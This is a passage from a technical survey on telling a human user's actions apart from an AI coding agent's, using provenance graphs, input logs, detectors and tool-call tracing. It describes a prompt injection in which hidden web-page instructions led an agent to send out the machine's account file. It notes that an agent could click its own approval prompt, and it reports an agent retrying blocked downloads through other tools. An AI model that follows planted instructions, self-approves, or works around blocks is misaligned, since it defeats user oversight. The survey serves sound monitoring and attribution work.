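Unlike these systems, *UIScope* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) produces a provenance graph, which includes windows, links and buttons as well as the usual processes and files. It collects interface events through the accessibility library that Windows provides for screen readers, and system events through Windows' built-in tracing. Neither requires changes to the applications. *Visible Forensic Investigation for Android Applications by Using Attack Scenario Reconstruction* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar combination for phones.

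UIScope assigns each system event to the preceding interface event in the same process. If Dana clicks "Save" and the editor then creates a file, the file belongs to that click. Background work such as a download may continue long after the user has moved on, so UIScope assigns later activity on a connection or file to whatever was active when the program first opened it. The result is a kind of execution unit, with a boundary at each user action.

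On 12 applications with little background activity, such as text editors and PDF readers, the two rules together assigned 99.97% of system events to the correct interface event. In Chrome, the figure was between 87% and 96%, and it generally fell as more sites stayed open. Collecting the interface events slowed 13 of 14 applications by less than 1% and the file transfer program FileZilla by 19%. On seven people's machines, the interface log grew by about 3 MB an hour.

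In the accuracy tests, an automation tool supplied the clicks. This is a sensible way to get repeatable results, but it means that UIScope traced the effects of a program's clicks almost perfectly. UIScope links an interface event to its consequences, and the tests don't address whether a person caused the event. The same limit appears in one of the paper's six attacks, in which an intruder used a stolen password for VNC, a remote desktop system, and transferred money through a bank login saved in Chrome. UIScope found the cause, but the person giving the input was not the machine's owner.

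### Agents that use the screen

Dana's agent works through files and commands. Other agents look at screenshots and operate programs with simulated clicks and keystrokes, or control a browser through its debugging interface. This undermines BINDER's assumption that unwanted software runs in the background without input, because these agents routinely generate input.

It also conflicts with UIScope's assumption that only one user action happens at a time and that changes on the screen are responses to that action. Suppose the agent clicks "Delete" in a file manager, and Dana clicks on a different folder in the same program just before the deletion reaches the disk. UIScope's rule would assign the deletion to her. The input flags would help here only if the collector stored them with each interface event. None of the eight fields that Yang and colleagues list as useful describes the physical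 source of a click. An agent that presses the button through the accessibility library would normally trigger the same "invoked" event as a mouse click.

Websites have even less evidence that a person gave the input. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports data from the security company Cequence about a consumer agent that launched in September 2026. On a large telecom carrier's site, the agent signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser. Customers may have supplied the login codes themselves, but a successful login would then show only that a person helped at the start.

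Cequence recognized the traffic by how quickly it switched to a new browser version. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the version, while the share of this traffic using it rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours, as it would in a centrally managed group of browsers. This is convincing evidence about thousands of sessions together, but it is weak evidence about any single session, which is what a customer's dispute over one purchase depends on.

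### What an approval click establishes

Many agents ask before they act, and their users' answers look like ideal evidence of a person's choice. If Dana's agent had displayed clean.sh that morning and she had clicked "Allow", her click might seem to prove that the choice was hers.

Dana's click would not change the initiating actor, because the agent's loop proposed the write and carried it out, and she let it continue. Her approval is some evidence that her request covered the script, which helps identify the instructing party. That evidence is stronger if the prompt showed the full deletion pattern than if it showed only "Write clean.sh?". An earlier click on "Always allow" may show only that she was tired of being asked.

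Gummadi and colleagues considered a prompt of this kind for Not-a-Bot. The attester would briefly take over the keyboard, mouse and screen to ask whether the user really wanted to send a message. They judged this technically the most reliable method but rejected it because Windows Vista's frequent approval prompts had annoyed users, and people who see too many prompts end up always clicking OK. A coding agent can easily ask for approval more often than Vista did.

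A person can also respond to a prompt without knowing it exists. In one of Yang and colleagues' test attacks, a web page offers a game in which the player presses Enter to control a bird. While the player holds the key down, the page opens a Windows permission dialog for running a program, with the OK button already selected. Releasing the key accepts the prompt and starts a malicious script. The input is genuine, since a person pressed a physical key.

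The main example in the UIScope paper concerns an invented office clerk, Bob, whose company notices a suspicious transfer from its bank account. Bob had clicked a button labeled "Get iPad" on a page he reached through a phishing email. An invisible frame on top of it held the bank's "Transfer" button, which received the click. The network log would show only that Bob's browser had contacted the bank. UIScope's graph shows two buttons in the same position, which strongly suggests that Bob was a victim and not a thief. Without the record of what was on the screen, a log of his mouse clicks would have made him look guilty.

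An approval record is therefore much more useful if it includes the exact text of the prompt and a fingerprint of the approved file or command. The fingerprint matters because the agent could edit clean.sh again after Dana approved it. The record should also say whether the response came from a physical device, since an agent that can click anywhere on the screen may be able to click "Allow" itself.

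### Confirmation in hardware

Security keys, small devices that sign a login request only after somebody touches them, make the response hard to fake. WebAuthn, the web standard for such logins, has separate flags for "user present", which a touch is enough to set, and "user verified", which requires something like a PIN or fingerprint. Only the second flag is evidence of who was there, and it isn't conclusive, because people can share PINs.

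Most security keys have no screen to show which request a touch will approve. Suppose Dana's code-hosting service requires a touch for every upload, and she and her agent both start one at about the same time. The key blinks and she touches it. The signature proves that someone was at the desk, but she may have approved the agent's upload thinking it was hers.

A trusted display closes this gap. Android 9 introduced Protected Confirmation, an optional feature in which a protected part of the phone shows a short message, waits for a physical button press and signs the message. Software elsewhere on the phone can't change the displayed text or press the button. A signed message such as "Delete /srv/customers.tar?" would be about the best evidence of consent that a device can produce. But someone would have to decide in advance that this deletion needed confirmation, and nobody expected "make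 release" to delete customer data. If every deletion during a build required confirmation, Dana would soon approve them without reading the messages.

### The evidence for "make release"

Suppose Dana's laptop had recorded everything described above. The log would contain 13 key presses from the built-in keyboard while the terminal had focus, with no sign of synthetic input. It would also record the same characters reaching her shell and make starting at 14:52:31. Together with the process lineage, this would be strong evidence that a person at the laptop was the initiating actor of the deletion. Identifying that person as Dana would require other evidence, such as a recent fingerprint login or a colleague who saw her there.

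Fewer keystrokes would make the record harder to interpret. If she had pressed the up arrow and Enter, both key presses would be genuine, but the command would have come from the shell's history, where the agent may have put it. If she had pasted a command that the agent suggested, the keyboard log would show only the paste shortcut and Enter. In both cases she would still be the initiating actor, even if the agent wrote the command.

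None of this shows what she knew about clean.sh. Make normally prints each command before running it, so the script's name may have appeared on her screen at 14:52:32. The archive was gone a second later. Even a complete screen recording would show at most that she had one second to notice a file name, and nothing in the name indicates that the script contains a faulty pattern.

### The privacy cost

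Recording all input means keylogging, which would capture Dana's passwords, her private messages and the sentences she deleted before sending. Only Dana would lose privacy, since the agent has no private life to expose. To prove that she did not give a particular command, she would have to let the laptop record her all day.

The systems above differ greatly in how much user data they need. BINDER and Not-a-Bot use the time of the last input and don't need to record which key was pressed. Gyrus reads the text of messages and decrypts web traffic to check it. UIScope stores window titles, link texts and web addresses, which reveal a good deal about a person's day even at 3 MB an hour. Yang and colleagues argue that US law lets employers monitor their own computers, that the accessibility library withholds passwords, and that existing techniques can mask other sensitive data. The legal argument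 covers only company computers in the United States, not Dana's own machine, and it doesn't settle whether employers should collect such data.

Most of the content is unnecessary for attribution. The system log already contains the command, so the input log only has to show that key presses preceded it. One line per command would be enough, giving the time, the device, the number of key presses, the terminal that received them and any synthetic-input flag. For Dana's release, it would read "14:52:31, built-in keyboard, 13 keys, pts0, not injected". This omits the letters and the intervals between keys, which can help identify a typist. Linux can already log terminal input through the login module pam_tty_audit, but that module stores the characters themselves. It also reads them from the terminal, where the agent's input and Dana's look the same, so it raises most of the same privacy concerns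 as a full key log but helps little with attribution.

Even a minimal log has to stay on to be useful. The seven users in Yang and colleagues' trial could turn the recording off whenever they liked, which was fair to them but left unexplained gaps. If Dana had paused the recorder at lunch to write a private message and forgotten to restart it, the log would contain no key presses for the afternoon's release. An investigator who took missing input as a sign that software had acted would conclude that the agent had issued the command.

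## Classifying agent and human behaviour from the graph

If Dana's laptop kept neither an agent marker nor a record of her input, an investigator would have only the pattern of activity to tell whether she or the agent acted. An agent may search folders, start programs and retry failed commands in ways that a person rarely does. Researchers have for years trained software to recognize patterns in provenance graphs, but their aim was to find attacks.

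### From a graph to an anomaly score

Han and colleagues argued in 2018 for detecting intrusions on a computer by searching for anomalies in its provenance graph. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) explains that such detectors learn what normal activity looks like and flag whatever is unusual. They can therefore catch kinds of attack that nobody has seen before.

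A detector typically first represents each process, file and connection in the graph as a list of numbers, based on details such as its name. It then combines each list with those of neighboring nodes, so that a shell started by a web server gets different numbers from one started by a terminal. A model that combines neighbors in this way is called a graph neural network.

The model is then trained on normal activity to do a task such as predicting what type of event connects two nodes. A common anomaly score is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the event that happened. If a web server reads its settings file and the model gave that event a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.1. If the server starts an unfamiliar program and the model gave that event a probability of 0.001, the score is 6.9. The detector flags every event that scores above some threshold.

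Over time, detectors have flagged smaller parts of the graph. UNICORN (2020) compresses the whole graph into a summary, which it updates as events arrive, and evaluates that summary. Kairos (2024) scores each event and uses the scores to find suspicious portions of the graph. Orthrus flags individual nodes and traces dependencies from them to reconstruct the attack. According to *ORTHRUS* (2025), this reduces the number of nodes an analyst must inspect by several orders of magnitude. Attribution would need this finer detail, because a dispute such as Dana's concerns one process.

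None of the three learned to tell agents from people. In their training data, "normal" means everything that happens without an attack. If Dana's agent had been running during the training period, its work would count as normal along with hers. If she had installed it afterward, the detector might flag much of its work, but also anything new she did herself. To tell the two apart, a detector would need examples of agent and human activity, each labeled with the actor that initiated it.

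### How well the attack detectors hold up

Most tests of these detectors report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Pick one malicious item and one benign item at random, and let *S*<sub>m</sub> and *S*<sub>b</sub> be their scores. Then

AUROC = P(*S*<sub>m</sub> > *S*<sub>b</sub>) + ½ P(*S*<sub>m</sub> = *S*<sub>b</sub>).

Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

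Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, put eight leading detectors into one framework. The original papers had reported near-perfect results, but Bilot and colleagues found nine shortcomings and concluded that none of the detectors was ready for practical use. A simple neural network matched the best detector on five of seven datasets from DARPA exercises.

In *How Far Should We Need to Go* (March 2026), Xiao, Jiang and colleagues tested five detectors on data from a large technology company's security services. In one experiment, they staged an attack on a Windows test machine and varied only the training data. The table shows the AUROC for the attack with three kinds of training data.

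| Detector | Trained on the same machine | Trained on a real user's Windows machine | Trained on a Linux machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Flash | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Orthrus | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Kairos | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| NodLink | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Xiao and colleagues summarize these results as drops of 27% across machines and 38% across platforms, by which they mean percentage points. Their tables also show an exception in which replacing the Linux training data with Windows data raised the average for an attack tested on Linux from 0.51 to 0.64. They suggest that the Windows data was more varied, so variety may sometimes matter more than a close match.

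A detector can also have a high AUROC and still miss most of an attack. In the first column, Orthrus scored 0.97 but found only one of the attack's 44 nodes at its default threshold.

False alarms were a larger problem on a machine whose activity changed every day. Xiao and colleagues trained the detectors on one day and tested them on the following week, which contained no attack. Three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of what they examined. Some of the flagged activity was rare, and some was new, such as a user downloading many images during an online meeting. In other cases, only a file name, command or address had changed. Grouping similar alerts and discarding the frequent ones cut NodLink's false-alarm rate from about 25% to about 10%.

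*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned detectors with a rule that flags any process whose program name or path did not appear in the training data. With every detector at its chosen threshold, the rule had the best F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, on all four main datasets. On one dataset, the detector Magic had an AUROC of 0.997 but found none of the attack's processes at its threshold. Attack processes were so rare there that the small share of benign processes with higher scores still outnumbered them.

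On Theia, the dataset with the most complete names and commands, Guerra and colleagues' own model clearly beat the other learned detectors. It also beat the simple rule when they lowered its threshold, but they chose that threshold by looking at the test results.

### What would carry over to agents and people

A rule about unfamiliar program names would do little to separate Dana from her agent, since both run git, make and rm. It would flag the agent program, but an agent marker identifies it more reliably. A learned classifier could take the same shortcut and score well in a test by matching one product's name or usual folders.

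The labels would be harder to produce than for attacks. Guerra and colleagues used labels that count a process as part of an attack if it lies on a path from the attack's origin to its final effects. The labels mark other processes that the attack influenced as "contaminated", and the scoring leaves them out. Anyone building a benchmark for agents would similarly have to decide whether to leave out processes that a person starts and an agent influences. Leaving them out would make the labels cleaner, but it would exclude the rm process that deleted Dana's archive.

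Each label also applies to a process for its whole life, even if an attacker took it over partway through. If a code editor saves files for both Dana and a built-in agent, a single label would misattribute the files saved for one of them.

Changing behavior would probably be a bigger problem for this classifier than for attack detectors, because both classes change. Dana's behavior changes when she moves to a new project, and the agent's changes when it gets a new model. She may also pick up commands from the agent, which would gradually make her activity look more like the agent's.

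### Malicious and benign agent sessions

King and colleagues built the ACE collection to find out how much kernel-level evidence helps detect attacks on agents. Its two classes are malicious and benign agent sessions. No person works in any of the 4,047 containers, so even a perfect score would not show that a detector can recognize a person.

A session counts as malicious if a planted attack had its intended effect, for example if a tool read a credentials file and sent it to an outside address. King and colleagues tested ten detectors on kernel events, on evidence from the agent program (chiefly the transcript and tool descriptions), and on both together. They divided the attacks into seven families, withheld one family at a time from training, and tested the detectors on the withheld family.

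XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, used 57 numbers per session from the kernel events, such as how many programs the session started. Its AUROC on unseen attack families was 0.750 with kernel events alone, 0.703 with the agent program's evidence alone, and 0.850 with both. The standard errors are between 0.06 and 0.08, so XGBoost's gain from combining the evidence is uncertain. However, seven of the ten detectors did best with both kinds of evidence.

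Transcripts and system call records complement each other because they miss different attacks. The transcript may contain no sign that a tool secretly copied a password into a log. The system calls may look ordinary when planted text only changes which document the agent recommends.

The best AUROC on unseen families, 0.922, came from a small language model trained on kernel events alone. The summaries it was trained on included network addresses and names of temporary files. When King and colleagues replaced most of these with placeholders and retrained the model, its AUROC fell to 0.759. Some of the original score may therefore reflect the particular addresses in the staged attacks.

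They also tested the standard rules of Falco, a widely used open-source monitor for Linux. Scoring each session by the number of rules it triggered gave an AUROC of 0.572, close to chance. Every session, including every benign one, triggered at least one rule. The rules treat starting a shell or writing a hidden temporary file as suspicious, which is sensible on a server, but coding agents do these things in ordinary sessions.

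Typical malicious and benign sessions were very similar, with a median of seven programs started in each class. The difference appeared only at the extremes, where 1% of malicious sessions started more than 23,453 programs, compared with more than 63 for the top 1% of benign sessions. A detector that relies on such extremes would miss the deletion of a single archive.

Detectors trained on one agent program may not recognize others. King and colleagues applied detectors trained on Claude Code sessions to another agent program running a different model, and one method, TabPFN, reached an AUROC of only 0.662. They traced the problem to a single feature, the number of files used in the temporary folder. TabPFN had learned a habit of Claude Code, which used at least one such file in every session, while the other program used none in 57% of its sessions.

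### Speed, retries and comments

Trent (2026), in *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts*, lists signs that an agent carried out an attack, including scripts full of explanatory comments, rapid recovery from errors and unusual sequences of tools. For example, in a ransomware operation described by the security company Sysdig, the attacking agent failed to create an administrator account and had a working fix about 31 seconds later. Trent writes that human attackers rarely explain themselves in their scripts, but gives no measured rates of these signs among human attackers or ordinary users, so it is unclear how often they would mislead an investigator.

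Comments in a script are mainly evidence of who wrote it. Long comments on each step of clean.sh would suggest that a model wrote it, but Dana could have copied the script from a chatbot. The comments also wouldn't show who ran it. A provenance graph usually doesn't contain comments, since most collectors don't record the data a process writes.

The rate at which processes start doesn't reliably distinguish an agent from a person. When Dana types "make release", make may start hundreds of processes within seconds, far faster than anyone could type. The pause between the end of one command and the start of the next separately entered command would be more informative. But it can also mislead, because an agent has to wait for its model during that pause, and a person can press the up arrow and Enter in about a second.

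Retries are ambiguous too. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) includes a log of OpenAI's Codex trying to download a Python installer on a protected machine. The security software blocked its first command, and the agent tried a variation one second later. About ten minutes later it made several more attempts, then switched to a different download tool within three seconds. Sophos notes that switching tools after a failure used to distinguish a human intruder from a simple script. Agents now do this routinely, so it may rule out a simple script but doesn't show whether a person or an agent was acting.

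Very long unbroken activity is stronger evidence. Practitioners interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) pointed to an agent that had been active on a code-hosting platform for 56 hours without a break, which no person could manage. They also expected this sign to become less useful, since an operator can tell an agent to work only during office hours. It would not help identify Dana's agent, because she used it for a short task during her own working day.

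### The closest controlled test

Canale and Soulis tested whether behavior alone could reveal an agent by building "behavioral twins". A twin runs the same script as an agent, with the same shell and pattern of connections, but contacts an ordinary web service instead of a language model. A detector that uses only behavior, and not the names of the software or the services it contacts, cannot tell the two apart, so it either misses the agent or falsely flags the twin. Similarly, a monitor in Chen and colleagues' work could not separate malicious file changes from legitimate ones.

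The experiment covered 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, each run five times on one Windows machine. One behavioral rule flagged programs such as Python or Node.js if they had a secure web connection and a shell among their children or grandchildren. It flagged nine of the 12 agents and four of the nine harmless workloads. A broader version, which applied to any program, flagged ten agents and four harmless workloads. Both rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary installation with npm, a tool that downloads software packages.

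Canale and Soulis's own detector, which also looks for a connection to a known model service, flagged no harmless workload and detected each agent in most of its runs. They say these figures overstate its accuracy, partly because they had corrected the detector using some of the same test cases. The failure of the two behavioral rules is a firmer result, but it applies only to rules based on process structure and the presence of connections. They leave open whether finer timing, such as how soon a command follows the end of a model's reply, would help.

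This experiment separates agents from other software. A person such as Dana is a less exact twin of an agent, because she takes breaks, makes typing errors and reads before she acts. To measure how much these differences help to tell the two apart, a study would need records of a person and an agent taking turns under one account, with each action correctly labelled by who initiated it. None of the datasets above has such records. ACE contains agents without people, the data behind the attack detectors labels attacks rather than who initiated each action, and Canale and Soulis' harmless workloads are automated.

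Such data seems feasible to collect. Researchers could label it by running each agent in its own control group, then remove the group, program names and process ancestry before training a classifier. They would also need to test the classifier on people and agent programs absent from the training data, because the attack detectors transferred so badly.

### Alarms that agents set off

Security companies already have records of people and agents working on the same machines. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reports on 16.9 million alerts handled by the security company Intezer, of which about 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI. Intezer classified 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as risks (such as an agent running with its permission prompts turned off), and 0.02% as attacks.

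The last figure amounts to about 15 alerts, and Fishbein found no case of a company's own agent causing a compromise. The confirmed attacks were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait. Coding agents did not set off all of the 73,000 alerts, which also include employees giving AI services access to their work accounts. Fishbein gives the growth as 685% between February and June 2026, which is nearly eightfold, and elsewhere as 18-fold in six months.

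CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) has a similar problem. CrowdStrike states in one summary that agents triggered 2.5 times as many leads as manual activity did, and in another that leads from agents grew 2.5 times as fast. Only the first claim compares the current number of leads.

The individual cases are more useful for attribution. In one week of alerts from June 2026, Sophos found that rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56% of the blocked agent activity, measured by number of machines. The most common trigger was a program decrypting the passwords or cookies stored in a browser. In the example Sophos examined, an agent was almost certainly just automating a browser session, but it used the same Windows function that an intruder would.

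Sophos traced these alerts to the agents by finding an agent program further up the process tree. Several of Fishbein's examples also list the parent processes, such as the code editor Cursor starting a shell that starts another program. In these cases, the behavior looked like an intruder's until the process lineage showed that it came from an agent. Fishbein recommends running agents in a container or virtual machine, partly because this makes their activity easier to distinguish from the user's.

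### How often an "agent" label would be wrong

Suppose a future classifier correctly labels 95% of the processes that agents start and wrongly labels only 5% of those that people start. Both figures are invented, and generous compared with most of the results above. If agents start a share *q* of all processes, the share of "agent" labels that are wrong is

0.05(1 − *q*) / [0.95*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*)].

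The table applies this to 10,000 processes.

| Started by agents | Correct "agent" labels | Wrong "agent" labels | "Agent" labels that are wrong | "User" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 17% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 7,600 | 100 | 1.3% | 17% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Most actions it labels "agent" are the user's own work on a machine where agents do little, while its "agent" labels are reliable where agents do nearly everything. On that second machine, however, about one in six actions labelled "user" was started by the agent. If 23% of user actions were falsely labelled "agent", a rate that three of the attack detectors exceeded on the changing machine, about half of the "agent" labels in the 20% row would be wrong.

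For an "agent" label to be 99% reliable in that row, the classifier could mislabel at most about 0.24% of the user's processes while still catching 95% of the agent's. Combining several signs could help, but only if their errors are independent. The errors from fast commands and quick retries probably aren't, since a script Dana wrote herself could produce both.

The right value of *q* also depends on the time of the action. Agents may have started 20% of the processes on Dana's laptop that day, but she had closed her agent hours before the release. If the record is complete enough to show that no agent was running at 14:52, *q* is zero at that time, and any "agent" label on the rm process is wrong.

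## Matching the agent's tool calls to system events

Dana's agent kept a transcript that lists its tool calls, so an investigator may not have to guess the actor from behavior, as a classifier does. If the investigator can match a tool call to the process it started, the initiating actor of that process is the agent's loop, even if the activity looks human. The match also links the process to the model's reply and the conversation before it, neither of which is in the system record.

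### Two incomplete records

A tool call that runs a script appears as a single entry in the transcript, whatever the script does. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a helper script that reads a user's login keys and uploads them. The transcript contains the command but not the files the script read or the server it contacted. A system record can contain both the files and the server, but it has no entry for the tool call.

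A tool call in the transcript also doesn't prove that the command ran, since Dana may have declined it. Even if it ran, the program may have received a different command from the one in the transcript. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed shell commands from 261 working sessions at a company, using stand-in programs that reported the text they received without executing it. On Windows, Claude Code's Bash tool altered 902 commands, which is 2.8% of its Bash commands and 12.0% of those that were long or had features such as doubled backslashes. When the tool merged doubled backslashes, 81% of the altered commands ran without a reported error.

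Linux was much safer. Yang and colleagues found no changes in more than 160,000 calls where the agent program passed the command to the shell as an argument. But if Dana had used Windows, and her agent had created clean.sh through a shell command, the transcript might show a harmless deletion pattern while the file contained a dangerous one.

The difference matters when assigning blame for a failed call. In a sample of 102 failed calls, a language model that read only the transcripts attributed 97 to the agent's model. The reference labels, mostly from two human annotators, attributed 56 to the software that delivered the command.

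### How AgentSight links a reply to its effects

AgentSight, the eBPF monitor that barely slowed Claude Code in the tests described earlier, captures the agent's messages itself and doesn't need the transcript. Zheng and colleagues describe a process with four steps:

1. The agent program encrypts its messages to the model with a library such as OpenSSL. AgentSight attaches probes to the library's read and write functions, where it copies each request before encryption and each reply after decryption.
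2. Other probes record when processes start, open files and connect to the network. A filter in the kernel keeps only the events of the agent and its descendants.
3. A program outside the kernel links each reply to the events that follow. It uses process lineage, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and matches between the reply's text and the arguments of system calls, such as a file name that appears in both.
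4. A second language model reads the linked events and looks for signs of an attack or a malfunction.

Suppose Dana's agent received a reply with a tool call to make clean.sh executable at 09:14:08.8, and chmod ran at 09:14:09.0. The chmod process descends from the agent, ran 200 milliseconds after the reply arrived and had "build/clean.sh" among its arguments, so its ancestry, timing and arguments all match the tool call.

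If the agent had asked Dana for permission and she had taken five seconds to answer, chmod would have run long after the window closed. The process's lineage would still lead to the agent, and its arguments would probably identify the right reply. But agents often repeat a command, for example to run the same tests after each edit, and then several replies contain the same arguments. The paper gives no rule for cases where the signals conflict.

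Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a prompt injection. They told a coding agent to download and build a C project whose README led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed the instructions, read the file that lists the machine's accounts, and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and captured the whole sequence from the web page to the upload. A second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its assigned task.

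This is a useful demonstration, but the reduction from 521 to 37 measures only how much less an analyst would have to read, not how many events AgentSight linked to the right reply. Zheng and colleagues write that their signals together "definitively establish causal relationships", which is too strong a claim for three case studies without a count of correct and incorrect links.

AgentSight would also have missed the deletion of Dana's archive, because make and rm descended from her shell and the filter would have discarded their events. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection about jobs that an agent schedules with cron, which run outside the agent's process tree and long after any time window. It bases this objection on AgentSight's design and leaves a side-by-side test to future work.

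### Linking only when one process fits

ExecWeave uses a stricter rule, which is easier to examine because Wong and Chen state it as a formula. Let *s* be a command that the agent reported, and let *K*(*s*) be the set of recorded processes that fit it. The rule is

φ(*s*) = *r* if *K*(*s*) = {*r*}, and φ(*s*) = ⊥ otherwise.

ExecWeave links the command to process *r* only if *r* is the one recorded process that fits. If none or several fit, the result is ⊥ (no link), which Wong and Chen call abstention.

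A process can be in *K*(*s*) only if it starts, or switches to a new program, within a search window that begins when the agent reports the command. The window closes after three seconds by default, or earlier if the agent records a result for the tool call or reports another command.

The process must also loosely resemble the command, but the same program name or the same arguments is enough. ExecWeave gives each link a score between 0.80 and 0.95 based on the type of match, but the score isn't a probability, and ExecWeave doesn't use it to choose between processes. ExecWeave also makes no link for some commands with more complicated shell syntax, which may be a serious restriction because agents often chain several commands in one tool call.

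Every link in ExecWeave's graph keeps a record of the evidence behind it, and ExecWeave can grade any finding based on those links:

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A | A system call record ties the effect to a process and marks the link as causal |
| B | Periodic checks of running processes tie the effect to a process, and the record marks the link as causal |
| C | The effect happened during the session but has no known process, or the record marks the link as non-causal |
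| D | ExecWeave inferred the link |
| U | There is too little information to classify the link |

A finding gets the lowest grade of any link it depends on. Suppose a tool call runs a script, and a system call record shows that the script's process opened a file for writing. The link from the process to the file can have grade A, but the link from the tool call to the process is an inference with grade D. The claim that the tool call changed the file therefore has grade D. The grade describes the type of evidence, so a D link may well be correct.

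Wong and Chen tested the rule on artificial event streams with known answers. When two suitable processes were present, ExecWeave made no link, while a version that always chose the process nearest in time made false links. In a negative control, where the right answer is to make no link, they removed the true process, and ExecWeave could then make the wrong link described earlier. They call this false uniqueness because the remaining process is unique only in the incomplete record.

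The ExecWeave paper reports no error rate. A simpler rule that matched only the program's path did as well as ExecWeave on the same event streams, so there is no evidence yet that ExecWeave's additional ways of matching improve accuracy.

### Two git commands in the same second

ExecWeave normally follows one program and its descendants, so commands run in a separate terminal wouldn't be mistaken for the agent's. But suppose Dana's agent runs inside her code editor, both of them run commands from there, and ExecWeave follows the whole editor. At 10:20:04.00, the agent reports the command "git status", which lists changed files. Its process starts 50 milliseconds later and takes over a second because the project is large. At 10:20:04.60, Dana runs "git clean -fd", which deletes files that git isn't tracking.

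Both processes start before the agent records its result, and both have the program name git. The table shows what happens if each process start has an independent 10% chance of going missing.

| Process starts in the record | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both | No link | 81% |
| Only the agent's "git status" | Correct link | 9% |
| Only Dana's "git clean" | Wrong link | 9% |
| Neither | No link | 1% |

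In the third row, the graph attributes Dana's deletion to a harmless request from the agent, with a score of at least 0.80. An investigator comparing the two commands would notice the mismatch, but a program processing thousands of links might not detect it.

When two processes could match the same tool call and the collector loses each process start with the same probability ℓ, correct and wrong links are equally likely, because each has probability ℓ(1 − ℓ). If the collector instead loses 20% of the agent's process starts and 10% of Dana's, 69% of the links are wrong.

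The overall error rate can still be low, because most tool calls have no competing process. If 5% have one, and the collector loses 10% of all process starts, about 0.5% of the links are wrong. But disputes are most likely when a person and an agent were doing similar things at the same time, which is also when the rule is most likely to link a call to the wrong process.

Abstaining can also mean giving up a correct match. When the record contains both processes, choosing the one that started nearest the request would give the right answer in this example. But if the agent had been waiting for Dana's permission when she ran her command, the nearest process would be hers. A long enough wait can cause false uniqueness even with a complete record. If the agent reports the command before asking for permission, and Dana takes ten seconds to approve it, the agent's git process starts after the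 three-second window has closed, and her own command may be the only candidate.

Requiring the arguments to match would prevent the wrong link in the table. But it would not help if both had run "git status", and it would miss commands whose arguments change before they reach the program, as some did on Windows.

### Passing an identifier along

When the agent program starts a process to carry out a tool call, it could give the process an identifier for that call. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing work through software, provides a format for such identifiers. It divides the work into timed steps called spans. Each span has its own identifier and that of its parent, and all the spans in one piece of work share a trace identifier.

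Anthropic's monitoring guide for Claude Code describes a tracing feature that is in beta and off by default. Each user prompt starts a trace, with spans for the model requests and tool calls that follow. When Claude Code runs a shell command, the new process inherits an environment variable called TRACEPARENT, which contains the identifiers of the trace and of the tool call's span. An environment variable is a named piece of text that a process normally passes on to its children.

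In the git example, the agent's process would have TRACEPARENT and Dana's would not. If the collector missed the agent's process, no process in the record would have the right identifier, so the investigator would find no link instead of a wrong one that shifted the blame to someone else.

The identifier is useful only if it is recorded. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* explains that a program normally reads the variable when it starts and can then attach its own spans to the trace. Ordinary commands such as git and rm ignore the variable, so the trace alone would end at the tool call. A system-level collector could save the variable for every new process, but the Linux audit service records a program's arguments and not its environment. eAudit might omit the variable because of its limit of 32 arguments and environment variables per command. The collector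 should save only this variable, since others often contain passwords or access keys.

Some tool calls don't start a process. In Dana's log, the agent program wrote clean.sh itself, so there was no child process to inherit the identifier. Claude Code can export an event for such a call with the same tool-call number as the transcript, but the kernel's record of the write doesn't contain that number. An investigator would again have to infer the match, this time from the file name and time. Anthropic also warns that the transcript's format changes between versions, so software that matches transcripts to kernel records can break with any release.

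An inherited identifier can also last too long. If the agent starts a test server and leaves it running, the server keeps the identifier of the tool call that started it. If Dana opens the test site in her browser an hour later, whatever the server does in response will still have that identifier. ExecWeave allows for this by recording a shared identifier as an exact match between records but not as proof of cause. As a related precaution, Claude Code's interactive sessions ignore any TRACEPARENT already in their environment, because it may be left over from other software.

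### Carrying the identifier through files

Like the other labels that processes inherit, TRACEPARENT would not have reached Dana's release.

When Claude Code successfully makes a git commit, which saves a set of changes to the project's history, its telemetry can include the commit's identifier. An investigator can look up that identifier months later, even on another machine. Recording it requires a setting that is off by default, and the identifier would not cover clean.sh unless the agent had committed that file.

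Bao and colleagues' AgentLoupe reads the model traffic at the encryption library, as AgentSight does, but assigns a label in the kernel as soon as it recognizes a prompt. The label then spreads through child processes and any files that AgentLoupe's rules cover, and it can be traced back to a particular exchange with the model. The mark in Agent-Warden, Cui and colleagues' monitor, spreads in much the same way but shows only that an agent was involved.

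On Dana's laptop, the label would pass from clean.sh to rm, and an investigator could trace the deletion directly to the conversation that produced the script.

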